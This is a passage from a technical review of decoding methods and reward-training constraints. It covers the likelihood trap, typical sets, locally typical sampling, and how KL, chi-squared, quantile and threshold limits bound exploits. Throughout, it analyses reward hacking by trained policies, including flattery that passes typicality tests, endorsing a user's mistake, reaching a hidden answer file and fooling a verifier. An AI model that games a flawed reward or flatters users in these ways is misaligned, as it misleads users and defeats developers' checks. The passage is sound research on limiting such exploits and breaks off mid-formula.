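Short text has a built-in advantage because its probability is the product of fewer token probabilities. A 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a total probability of about one in a million. If the model gives a one in 10,000 chance to stopping immediately, the empty translation is about 100 times as probable. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all of those above 40 tokens.

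Forbidding very short translations helped only a little, because many of the new most probable translations were barely longer than the minimum. But when Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be as long as the human one, exact search scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences. So the most probable translation is good when it has the right length.

In open-ended writing, the problem is instead repetition. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a story about unicorns, and beam search produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that for most phrases, even randomly chosen ones, each repetition makes the next more probable. Suppose that after a few rounds each token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 95%. The model then repeats the whole phrase with a probability of 60%, while ten tokens of fresh text at 2.5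 nats each have a probability of about one in 70 billion, so beam search keeps choosing the repetition.

### Human ratings across the range of probability

These studies looked mainly at the most probable text. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality changes across a range of likelihoods. They gave a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters the first 20 words of various texts and had it write exactly 30 more tokens, so that no continuation could be more probable just because it was shorter. Then 146 paid raters judged 100 continuations with widely different probabilities on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

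Average quality rose with log-probability up to about −58, or 1.9 nats per token, and then fell. The researchers call this the likelihood trap and give examples from both sides of the peak.

| Start of the text | Continuation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A football report | Repeats the report's opening | −14 |
| A football report | Reasonable | −74 |
| A complaint about a phone menu | Repeats the complaint | −23 |
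| A complaint about a phone menu | Reasonable | −86 |
| A complaint about a phone menu | Nonsense | −229 |

The repetition in the football report is about $10^{26}$ times as probable as the reasonable continuation. A base model still writes sensible text most of the time, because there are vastly more sensible continuations than repetitive ones. But an optimizer that can choose any allowed output can pick a repetitive one, however few there are.

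The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each point on the curve averages only five continuations, and the raters in a follow-up test agreed only weakly with one another. Both examples of reasonable text lie well below −58, so a threshold set at the peak would have rejected them.

Zhang and colleagues then based a decoding method, selective sampling, on the curve. It discards every continuation with a log-probability above −58 and favours the more probable ones among the rest by raising the probability of each whole continuation to a power greater than 1 and rescaling. Ordinary decoders adjust probabilities one token at a time. They compared selective sampling with nucleus sampling, top-k and token-by-token temperature sampling, using almost 10,000 texts and 38,000 paired ratings. At equal diversity, selective sampling did worse than every other method, and nucleus sampling did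 best when diversity was low.

Part of the explanation is that a text's total log-probability doesn't show how the probability is spread across its tokens. A 30-token text can have a total of −60 nats because each token has a log-probability of −2, or because 29 tokens have −1.6 and one has −13.6, which is a probability of about one in a million. The second text probably contains an obvious mistake. Nucleus sampling would block that token, while selective sampling treats the two texts alike. Raters preferred the output of one token-by-token method to plain samples with the same total probability, which supports this explanation.

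The fixed cutoff also caused problems. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples lay above it, but for others it removed nearly half the samples, and those left were worse. When a prompt has an obvious continuation, even good text can have a high probability. Any upper or lower limit on the probability of whole outputs has to allow for this.

### The trap depends on the task

Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) later made similar comparisons on five tasks in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*. More probable text was generally better in translation and summarization, and raters preferred beam-search summaries to human-written ones. In story writing, higher probability was associated with lower quality. The table shows how often stories from a medium-sized GPT-2 ended in a loop.

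| Source of the story | Ended in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 19.3 |
| Plain sampling | 0.13% | 33.0 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 0.53% | 7.4 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.85 | 5.65% | 6.3 |
| Beam search, five texts at once | 90.7% | 1.1 |
| Most probable token every time | 98.5% | 1.1 |

Cutting off the tail of improbable tokens made loops more common, by a factor of more than 40 with nucleus sampling. A token that would break a loop is often improbable in that context, so a threshold strict enough to remove nonsense can also remove that token. Outside story writing, fewer than 1% of texts ended in a loop with any method. Short factual answers resemble translation more than fiction, and high probability may be a fair guide to quality for such tasks.

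### Where the bad peaks come from

Length and self-reinforcing repetition explain many of the failures. A third cause is that good answers can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives an informative reply 99% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings, and says "I don't know" 1% of the time. "I don't know" is then about 10,000 times as probable as any single informative reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is a reasonable reply in conversation, but that a chatbot that gives it at every turn is a poor conversation partner.

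The most probable text can be poor even when the model is correct. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a tiny amount of repetitive or blank material in the training data is enough to cause this. Suppose one translation in 10,000 is blank by accident, while correct translations of a long sentence vary so much that no single version has a probability above one in 100,000. A perfect model of this data would give the blank translation the highest probability. Cleaner data should then help, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that avoided the problem by training on a much smaller, carefully checked dataset.

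Model errors matter too, as the unreliable tail shows. Better prediction should reduce the loops these errors cause, but it won't remove blank replies that appear in the training data.

### Does the effect persist in newer models?

Yoshida and Goyal searched exactly for the most probable outputs of several variants of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-7B and still found various kinds of degenerate text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on the same question, reports that the most probable output was often still empty, especially for open-ended requests. When the most probable output of an instruction-tuned version was not empty, it was usually good. Finlayson and colleagues also note that modern models produce fewer loops than older ones when the software always picks the most probable token.

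These results suggest that instruction training fixes much of what is wrong with the most probable outputs, but not the problem with length. LLaMA-7B is far weaker than the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so how often the newer models' most probable outputs are empty or repetitive is still unknown. The argument about contaminated data gives some reason to expect that some are still empty.

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) shows that, among large samples from a reward-trained model of any size, those less probable under the base model earn more reward on average. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy in section 2, in which $\log \pi^*(y)$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant. Over a large sample from $\pi^*$, the average of $\log \pi^*$ settles near a fixed value. If the average of $\log \pi_{\text{base}}$ is one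 nat lower in one sample than in another, the average reward must therefore be about $\beta$ higher. The paper suggests using this to trade probability for quality, for instance by sampling at a higher temperature. That advice is sound if the reward is accurate. If the reward is flawed, the extra score may come from exploits instead of better text, and the formula holds in both cases.

### Likelihood in preference training

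Direct preference methods such as DPO (section 4) raise the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. The probability of both can fall as long as the gap between them widens. Several developers, including those of Llama 3.1, therefore add a term that keeps the preferred replies probable.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models perform better when preferred replies are more probable. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, with six settings for each. A separate reward model then compared the trained models' answers with those of other companies' models. Performance first rose and then fell as the preferred replies became more probable, and a curve fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line. With DPO and one of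 the other methods, a very large gap in probability between preferred and rejected replies also went with worse performance after about 1,000 training steps.

Models that gave the preferred replies a higher probability remembered facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability produced more varied answers and did better on new prompts. Shi and colleagues identify two signs that this probability has fallen too far, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. One is a fall in the entropy of those ten, which suggests that other tokens have become more probable than those in the preferred replies. The other is a fall in their combined probability, which makes the output more random and can lead a model to switch languages in the middle of an answer.

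This over-optimization differs from the likelihood trap, which concerns the quality of a model's own most probable text. Shi and colleagues instead measure how probable the trained policy makes a fixed set of good replies. A moderate likelihood term can still help, even though pushing likelihood ever higher does not. In a comparison by Dai and colleagues, DPO beat the initial model 65.9% of the time, and a version with an added likelihood term did so 70.6% of the time.

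### One allowed output, every time

As explained in section 1, a threshold doesn't limit how often the policy may use an output that passes. If each kind of reply to the user with a mistaken belief in section 2 is treated as a single output, a threshold of 5% rejects the reply that endorses the mistake, which has a base probability of 1%, so the best policy for the proxy always corrects the user. With a threshold of 0.5%, the best policy always endorses the mistake, because that reply now passes and scores highest. The idealized policy in the proof by Dai and colleagues also gives the same reply to a prompt each time, because it picks the highest-valued supported token at every step.

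A threshold is harder to choose for real replies. A flattering answer can be short and formulaic, while a careful correction is longer and can be worded in many ways. Any particular correction may then be less probable than the stock compliment, even if the base model corrects users far more often than it flatters them. A threshold on the probability of whole outputs could therefore reject the corrections and keep the flattery.

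Adding a KL penalty limits the repetition. The best policy is then the one from section 2, restricted to allowed outputs and rescaled. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, a 5% threshold raises the share of corrections from 28.8% to 99.6%, so the combination works very well when the exploit is rarer than every good reply. The threshold does not exclude the repeated football report, because any lower limit that admits the reasonable continuation at −74 also admits the repetition at −14. A typical set adds the upper limit needed to exclude that text.

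## Typical sets

A typical set limits probability from both sides, by keeping each output's surprise per token close to the base model's entropy per token. For outputs of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathcal{T}_\epsilon = \left\{\, y : \left| -\frac{1}{T} \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) - H \right| < \epsilon \,\right\},$$

where $H$ is the entropy per token and $\epsilon$ sets the width of the band.

The 30-token continuations in section 6 illustrate the advantage. The reasonable ones had a surprise of about 2.5 and 2.9 nats per token, the repetitive ones 0.5 and 0.8, and the nonsense 7.6. A band from 1.5 to 3.5 nats sorts all five correctly, which no single threshold can do. (It is easy to choose such a band after seeing the examples.)

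### The coin and the equipartition theorem

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel et al., 2022) explains typicality with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51.1. Any particular sequence with 60 heads has a log-probability of −67.3, so it is about 11 million times less probable. Yet getting 100 heads would be far more surprising than getting 60, because only one sequence has 100 heads, while about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ have 60.

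A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.673 nats per flip. In 100 flips, a sequence with 60 heads has exactly this average surprise per flip, while the all-heads sequence has only 0.511 nats. A typical set that allows deviations of less than 0.162 nats per flip from the entropy therefore excludes the all-heads sequence, which is the most probable one.

The asymptotic equipartition theorem states that, however narrow the band, the typical set contains nearly all of the probability once sequences are long enough. For the coin, this follows from the law of large numbers, because the surprise per flip is an average of independent quantities whose expected value is the entropy, so it settles near the entropy. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the typical set contains about 64% of the probability for 100 flips and 99.9% for 1,000. Each typical sequence has a probability of roughly $e^{-TH}$,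 so there are roughly $e^{TH}$ of them.

When the theorem holds, a typical-set limit rejects almost none of the base model's outputs. The limit matters only for a policy that has learned to produce outputs outside the typical set.

### Three policies for the same coin

The table compares three policies that replace the coin. The formula in section 2 gives the KL divergence as the policy's average surprise under the base model minus the policy's entropy.

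| Policy | Typical? | Average surprise (nats) | Policy's entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 heads | No | 51.1 | 0 | 51.1 |
| A random sequence with 60 heads | Yes | 67.3 | 64.8 | 2.5 |
| One fixed sequence with 60 heads | Yes | 67.3 | 0 | 67.3 |

A typical-set limit rejects the policy that always produces 100 heads and accepts the other two. Like a likelihood threshold, it doesn't limit how often a policy repeats an allowed output. If a flaw in the proxy gives one 60-heads sequence the highest score, the optimizer can produce that sequence every time.

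The KL penalty ranks the policies differently. It is largest for the policy that always outputs the same 60-heads sequence, and among policies that always repeat one sequence, it is smallest for 100 heads. A typical set therefore excludes output that is too predictable, while a KL penalty discourages a policy from fixing on any single output.

Policies that produce only typical text can differ widely in their KL divergence from the base model. A policy that samples from the base model and discards atypical outputs has a divergence close to zero. One that always writes the same typical 200-token reply, at 2.5 nats per token, has a divergence of about 500 nats. Checking that a policy's outputs are typical therefore reveals very little about how far its distribution has moved.

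### Where language departs from the theorem

For processes with memory, the standard theorem requires the process to be stationary and ergodic. In a stationary process, the next token's probabilities depend on the preceding text but not on the token's position. In an ergodic process, the statistics of the whole process can be estimated from one long enough sample. Meister and colleagues point out that the end-of-text marker breaks ergodicity because nothing else can follow it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes the output of language models as neither stationary nor ergodic.

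Suppose a model answers a prompt half the time with a table of figures, averaging 0.5 nats of surprisal per token, and half the time with an equally long story, averaging 3 nats per token. The entropy is about 1.75 nats per token, but no output is close to that value, so a filter that accepts only a narrow band around it would reject everything the model writes.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version of the theorem that needs neither property. They compare a text's surprise with the entropy along its own path:

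$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ -\log \pi(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - H_t \Big] \to 0,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's distribution for token $t$, given the text so far. Whatever that text is, the expected surprise of the next token equals $H_t$, so each bracket has an expected value of zero. If no token that the model can choose has a surprise above some fixed limit, the average of the brackets shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Tables and stories then both count as typical, because the comparison uses low entropies for the tables and high ones for the stories.

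This version solves the problem with mixed outputs but allows repetitive loops again. Suppose a phrase has repeated so often that its next token has a probability of 99.9%, with the rest spread evenly over 100 other tokens. Continuing the loop has a surprise of 0.001 nats and the entropy is 0.013 nats, so the two differ by only 0.012 nats. In experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, Mudireddy and colleagues found that the surprise of very long generated texts stayed close to the entropy even when the texts were repetitive and ungrammatical.

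They also tested text that Llama had not written. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both had a surprise several standard deviations above the entropy, so a typical-set limit based on Llama would reject competent writing. Part of this gap arises because the entropies covered only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. This leaves out the tail, so even a plain sample from Llama would have looked somewhat too surprising.

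Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama had evidently memorized, instead had surprise below the entropy. The entropy averaged only 0.11 bits per token along the *Alice* excerpt. The upper limit on probability therefore excludes some of the best-known prose in English along with the loops, though a developer might want to discourage recitation.

Even if the standard theorem applied exactly, the typical set would not guarantee quality, because plain sampling already draws almost entirely from it and plain samples from imperfect models are often incoherent. Meister and colleagues give this as a reason to look for a stricter rule.

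### Locally typical sampling

Their rule applies the band to every token instead of the average. A text is locally typical if, at each step,

$$\left| -\log \pi(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - H_t \right| < \epsilon.$$

Meister and colleagues base the rule on research into how people speak. Speakers tend to avoid words that carry very little or very much information, which keeps communication efficient without risking misunderstanding. In human-written text for three tasks, they found that the difference between a token's surprise and the model's entropy clustered around zero. Like a token threshold, the rule stops predictable tokens from offsetting a bizarre one.

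To choose each token, the sampling algorithm takes these steps:

1. Calculate the entropy of the model's distribution for the next token.
2. For each token, calculate the distance between its surprise and the entropy.
3. Sort the tokens from the smallest distance to the largest.
4. Keep tokens from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to at least $\tau$.
5. Rescale the kept probabilities to add up to 1, and draw a token.

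Suppose that a story continues "She ordered a", and the next token has an entropy of 1.905 nats.

| Next token | Probability | Surprise | Distance from entropy | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 40% | 0.916 | 0.989 | 4 |
| tea | 18% | 1.715 | 0.190 | 2 |
| beer | 15% | 1.897 | 0.008 | 1 |
| juice | 12% | 2.120 | 0.215 | 3 |
| 15 others | 1% each | 4.605 | 2.700 | 5 to 19 |

With $\tau = 0.2$, the algorithm keeps beer and tea and excludes coffee, the most probable token. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.2$ would keep only coffee. With $\tau$ and $p$ both at 0.8, the two methods keep the same four drinks.

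*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as deliberately avoiding the most probable output, which it does in the example above but not in every context. When one token has a probability of 95%, the entropy is low and that token's surprisal is usually the closest to it, so the algorithm keeps the token. It would also do this inside a repetition loop.

The token-by-token rule can turn the coin into a source of 100 heads every time, the sequence that the original typical set was meant to exclude. Heads has a surprise of 0.511 nats, which is 0.162 away from the entropy, while tails is 0.243 away. Heads therefore comes first in the list, and with any $\tau$ up to 0.6 the algorithm keeps only heads. With a larger $\tau$, it keeps both sides and flips the coin as usual.

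### Human ratings and later evaluations

Meister and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on stories written in response to prompts and compared sampling methods. For each method, five raters judged 200 stories for fluency, coherence and interest on a scale from 1 to 5. MAUVE is an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human-written ones, with 1 as the best score.

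| Source of the story | Human rating | Repetition | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.12 | 0.28 | |
| Plain sampling | 4.13 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 4.09 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.31 | 0.96 |

The raters hardly distinguished the sources in the experiment, whose average ratings all lay between 4.09 and 4.15, with a standard error of 0.02. A setting of locally typical sampling had the highest average, but its lead over human writers was about one standard error. The same setting had the lowest MAUVE score. In summarization, the best typical setting scored 4.32, compared with 4.35 for beam search and 4.31 for people, with a standard error of 0.03.

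The advantage in repetition is more convincing. Most values of $\tau$ gave stories about as repetitive as human ones, while many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling gave more repetitive stories. But plain sampling, which has nothing to tune, produced the least repetition of the methods in the table.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes the method as less widely used than nucleus sampling and says its band is hard to tune. The claim about tuning conflicts with Meister and colleagues' finding on repetition, though they tuned $\tau$, the share of probability to keep, rather than the width of the band.

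Evaluations of samplers are also somewhat suspect when the differences are this small. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) reported that people preferred min-p sampling to nucleus sampling. Min-p sampling excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the 2024 analysis had left out the scores for a second baseline, which made up a third of all the scores collected.

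The choice of sampler matters less for models that have had instruction or preference training. Yang and colleagues tested science and mathematics questions, first with a low temperature and nucleus sampling, then with plain sampling. Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% correct, while its instruction-tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The effect was weaker in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, whose tuned version still fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

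### Reward against likelihood in large samples

Equipartition applies more cleanly to reward-trained models if each whole text, instead of each token, counts as one draw. Texts sampled separately are independent, so the law of large numbers applies without any assumption about language. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* uses this to derive the trade-off between reward and base probability mentioned in section 6.

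Over a sample of $N$ texts from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the average of $\log \pi^*$ settles near $-H(\pi^*)$, the negative of the policy's entropy per text. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ from section 2 gives

$$\bar r \approx \beta \big( \log Z - H(\pi^*) \big) - \beta\, \overline{\log \pi_{\text{base}}},$$

where the bars denote averages over the sample. The first term is a constant, so average reward falls in a straight line, with slope $-\beta$, as average base log-probability rises. The probability that the average of $\log \pi^*$ misses its expected value by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $V/(N\epsilon^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of $\log \pi^*(y)$. For transformers, the paper proves that this probability shrinks exponentially with $N$.

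Among individual texts that the trained policy writes equally often, a higher score exactly offsets a lower base probability. A lower limit on base probability therefore removes the highest-scoring of these texts first, and an upper limit removes the lowest-scoring first. The highest-scoring texts may be the best work or exploits, depending on the proxy.

The paper tested the relationship between base probability and reward in a reward-trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using several samplers, including locally typical sampling, at five temperatures. Across individual texts, the rank correlation was 0.38. Across whole samples, or corpora, the correlation was −0.93. This kind of reversal between individuals and groups is called Simpson's paradox.

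The paper explains that a clear, helpful reply tends to be both more probable and better rewarded than a muddled one. If the clear reply has a base log-probability of −40 and a reward of 3, and the muddled one has −50 and 1, then at $\beta = 1$ the policy writes the clear reply about 160,000 times as often. The sum $\log \pi_{\text{base}} + r/\beta$ can thus vary a great deal between texts. But its average over a large corpus is nearly fixed, so an increase in the average of one term has to come with a decrease in the average of the other.

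This explanation is incomplete. If a developer draws many corpora from the same policy with the same sampler, the corpus averages have exactly the same correlation as the single texts, however large the corpora are. Larger corpora only bring both averages closer to fixed values. The measured reversal must therefore come largely from differences between samplers and temperatures. The 50,000 corpora were resampled from only 25 combinations of sampler and temperature, with 2,000 texts each, so the correlation of −0.93 rests on far fewer than 50,000 independent points.

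At a temperature of 1, every sampler that restricted the choice of tokens produced text with a higher base probability and a lower average proxy reward than plain sampling did. This included locally typical sampling, which nobody had designed to counter exploitation.

### Whose typical set

Developers have to decide which model defines "typical", and the candidates differ greatly. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, which is $e$ raised to the entropy per token and can be read as the effective number of plausible next tokens. Across several tasks and the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, instruction and preference training reduced it by a factor of two to five. At the start of a reply, it fell by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2, which corresponds to a drop in entropy from 2.5 nats to 0.18.

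A pretrained model's typical set may therefore be a poor fit for an assistant. Yang and colleagues had the untuned Llama-3-70B write answers, with a small instruction-tuned model supplying a word whenever the large model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped. They suggest that tuning mainly makes a model begin in a certain style, for instance with "Sure", after which the continuation is already predictable under the pretrained model. If so, a band around the pretrained model's overall entropy could reject ordinary assistant replies as too probable.

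The supervised fine-tuned model is a more natural choice, and it is often the base model for reward training. In one openly released training sequence, Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 4.05 for story writing before fine-tuning, 2.35 after it, and 2.17 after preference training or reinforcement learning. By the $e^{TH}$ rule, these correspond to roughly $10^{61}$, $10^{37}$ and $10^{34}$ typical texts of 100 tokens. Fine-tuning removes nearly all of the original set, but an optimizer still has roughly $10^{37}$ texts to search for an exploit. The stage that narrows the distribution most varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42% and preference training by 21%, while in the 13-billion-parameter version the reductions were 15% and 26%.

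The policy under training is the worst choice of reference distribution for a typicality test. By the asymptotic equipartition property, almost every long output a model generates is typical for that model, including outputs that exploit the reward. For example, if a model has learned to flatter its users, its flattery would pass a test against its own typical set.

A single band for the whole reply is also too crude, because the branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, and it fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced part of the model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. It also rose in a small simulation of an agent when a message invalidated part of the agent's plan. An agent's typical surprise therefore depends on what its tools return, and a fixed band would be too strict just after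 an unexpected error.

### Typicality as a test for unusual inputs

Researchers have used typical sets more often to detect unusual inputs than to restrict outputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from a puzzle about image models. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data, yet it never generated anything that looked like a house number. Like the 100 heads, pictures of house numbers are individually probable but practically never appear among the model's samples.

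Their test averages the model's surprise over a batch of inputs and measures how far that average is from the model's entropy. They set the permitted distance by repeating the calculation on batches of ordinary data not used in training. With two pictures per batch, the test flagged 42% of the house-number batches, and with ten it flagged all of them. It wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary batches.

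Testing replies in batches could also help detect drift during reward training. One suspiciously predictable reply is weak evidence, but if 25 replies to different prompts all have slightly low surprise, the policy has probably drifted. However, the test can fail completely when unusual data have normal average surprise. An image model trained on celebrity faces gave photographs of animals and vehicles almost the same range of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. With a different model, trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of letter images, even with 25 images in each batch.

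In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) construct an outlier of this kind. They draw two numbers whose squares average exactly 1, the value the test checks for, and repeat the pair to the end of the sequence. The sequence passes the test despite its obvious repetition. Their alternative test looks for correlations between the model's errors at different positions, so it detects the repetition. On standard image datasets, it ranked best on average, although the two-sided likelihood test clearly beat it on one pair of datasets.

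Text can have a normal average in the same way. If a 100-token reply consists of 80 tokens of a loop at 0.05 nats each and 20 tokens of gibberish at 12.3 nats each, it averages 2.5 nats per token, the same as ordinary prose, so it passes a band on the average. Locally typical sampling would block the gibberish if $\tau$ is not too close to 1.

No version of the typical-set constraint blocks a fluent falsehood, because surprise measures how expected a word is, and many exploits consist of expected words in the wrong place. Suppose the base model gives "correct" and "wrong" a probability of 50% each after "Your answer is". Both words have a surprise of 0.69 nats, which equals the entropy. An optimizer can choose "correct" every time to please the user, even when the answer is wrong, and each reply remains typical.

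Surprise also predicts output quality less well on unfamiliar material. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) measured how well a summarization model's perplexity predicted human ratings of its summaries. The rank correlation was 0.256 for news articles like those in its training data and 0.068 for a different kind of dataset. Reward models are also least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so a typical-set limit may be weakest on the inputs where developers most need it.

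### Reward training inside a typical set

Almost nobody seems to have tested a typical set as a limit during reward training. The only experiment that comes close is the Stanford student project from section 6, in which Qian and colleagues compared different masks. One mask used the locally typical rule with $\tau = 0.2$, and it did poorly on held-out film reviews.

| Mask during training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
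|---|---|---|
| None | 0.919 | 46.8 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.982 | 64.4 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 0.845 | 73.5 |

The typical mask produced the lowest reward of the three and the least natural text. A sample continuation was grammatical only in places and made little sense. Qian and colleagues suspected that the mask needed more tuning. They had chosen $\tau$ on a different task, in which the model had to write increasing numbers.

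A lower sentiment score would be welcome if the mask had blocked exploits, but the experiment did not measure true reward and so could not check this. Like the project's other masks, this one changed with the policy during training instead of staying tied to the base model. A test of the original idea would keep the base model's typical set fixed throughout training, add a KL penalty to stop the policy from repeating a single typical reply, and score the results with a judge that the policy had not trained against. No published experiment appears to have done this with a language model of any size.

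## What each limit preserves on the same test cases

Developers use all five limits to keep a model's behaviour normal, but "normal" means something different under each of them.

### What counts as normal

Suppose the base model for a customer-service agent offers a refund in 10% of its replies, and reward training produces a policy that offers one in every reply.

Under KL penalties, chi-squared penalties and quantile selection, normal behaviour means doing each thing about as often as the base model does. By this standard the policy has changed a lot, because refund offers are ten times as common. The KL divergence is 2.3 nats, the chi-squared divergence is 9, and a quantilizer could make this change only with a $q$ of 10% or less.

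Under a likelihood threshold, text is normal if the base model is reasonably likely to write it. Refund offers meet that standard, so the policy passes. Under a typical-set limit, text is normal if it has about the usual surprise per token. The policy passes this limit too, because a refund offer is roughly as predictable as any other reply. Under the limits on visited states from section 4, the usual situations are normal. If the agent can pay the refunds it offers, the company's account soon falls to levels it never reaches under the base model, and such a limit would penalize that.

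None of these standards depends on whether the customer deserved a refund.

A fair comparison needs equal settings. A quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99, so the cases below use those values as limits. Suppose that a policy raises the total probability of one kind of output from $p$ to $P$ and scales everything else down by the same factor, which is the cheapest way to make the change. Its divergences are then

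$$\mathrm{KL} = P \log \frac{P}{p} + (1-P) \log \frac{1-P}{1-p}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(P-p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

Setting these to 4.6 and 99 and solving for $P$ gives the highest frequency each limit permits. The quantilizer's maximum is $100p$. A policy reaches the maximum only if the proxy rewards the output enough.

### Repetitive and empty text

Blank and repetitive replies become a problem when the proxy favours them, as it in effect did for the silent teacher in section 3. Suppose the base model leaves one reply in 10,000 blank. The quantilizer could return blanks up to 1% of the time, while the chi-squared limit permits 10% and the KL limit 57%. These percentages would be the same for any other output that is equally rare under the base model.

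A threshold on whole outputs always permits a blank reply, because a blank can easily be the most probable single output. A per-token cutoff of 0.1% blocks it, because a blank reply consists of one token, the end-of-text marker, which has a surprise of 9.2 nats here (a probability of about 0.01%). A typical-set band around 2.5 nats per token also blocks it, because the token is too surprising rather than too predictable.

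The token cutoff fails to exclude loops because their tokens become highly probable. A typical set based on average surprise can still exclude the reply if the loop fills enough of it. If ordinary text averages 2.5 nats per token, the loop averages 0.05 nats and the lower limit is 1.5 nats, the loop must make up more than about 41% of the tokens.

### A fluent exploit found once in a million outputs

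Now suppose that the exploit is a well-written reply of a kind that the base model produces once in a million outputs. The quantilizer can raise its frequency to $10^{-6} / 0.01 = 10^{-4}$, or 0.01%. For the chi-squared limit, $P$ is about $\sqrt{99 \times 10^{-6}}$, which is 0.00995, or 1%. For the KL limit, trying $P = 0.38$ gives

$$0.38 \log \frac{0.38}{10^{-6}} + 0.62 \log 0.62 \approx 4.88 - 0.30 \approx 4.6,$$

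so the exploit can make up 38% of the policy's replies. The gap between the limits widens as the exploit becomes rarer.

| Frequency under the base model | Quantile, q = 1% | Chi-squared, 99 | KL, 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

For rare exploits, the maximum probability that a quantilizer allows falls in proportion to the exploit's base probability. The maximum under a chi-squared limit falls with the square root of the base probability, and the maximum under a KL limit falls only slowly.

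Developers usually set a penalty weight instead of a fixed limit, so how far the policy moves depends on the reward. Under a KL penalty, the exploit reaches a probability of 38% if it scores $13.3\beta$ higher than everything else. At $\beta = 0.05$, that is an advantage of 0.67 units of reward.

Likelihood thresholds and typical sets either forbid the exploit or allow it every time, and they will often allow a fluent one. An output one million times less probable than its honest counterpart has 13.8 nats more surprisal, which is only 0.14 nats per token over 100 tokens. A typical set wide enough for ordinary variation in prose would not exclude it.

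Whether a token threshold blocks the exploit depends on how the improbability is spread across tokens. If the exploit begins with one very unusual token, perhaps part of the path to a hidden answer file, a cutoff of 0.01% blocks it. But ten consecutive tokens with a probability of 25% each also have a combined probability of about one in a million, and no reasonable cutoff would reject any of them.

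### A flaw in one output out of five

Suppose instead that 20% of the base model's replies endorse a user's mistake. A policy that always endorses the mistake has a KL divergence of $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of 4. Quantile selection with $q = 10\%$ does not restrain this flaw at all, because it allows such replies to become ten times as common, and a fivefold increase is enough for every reply to endorse the mistake.

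Much tighter limits help a little. With a quantilizer at $q = 50\%$, the flaw can reach 40%. Under equivalent limits, it can reach 60% with chi-squared and 75% with KL. To keep it below 25%, a quantilizer would need a $q$ above 80%, which leaves hardly any selection for better replies.

A KL penalty shows the same contrast between common and rare exploits. At $\beta = 0.05$, a reward advantage of 0.2 raises the common flaw from 20% to 93% of replies, but the one-in-a-million exploit only to 0.005%.

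Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general bound of this kind. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program accepts or rejects each output. They assume that the program accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If $p_H$ is the probability of a hack, then

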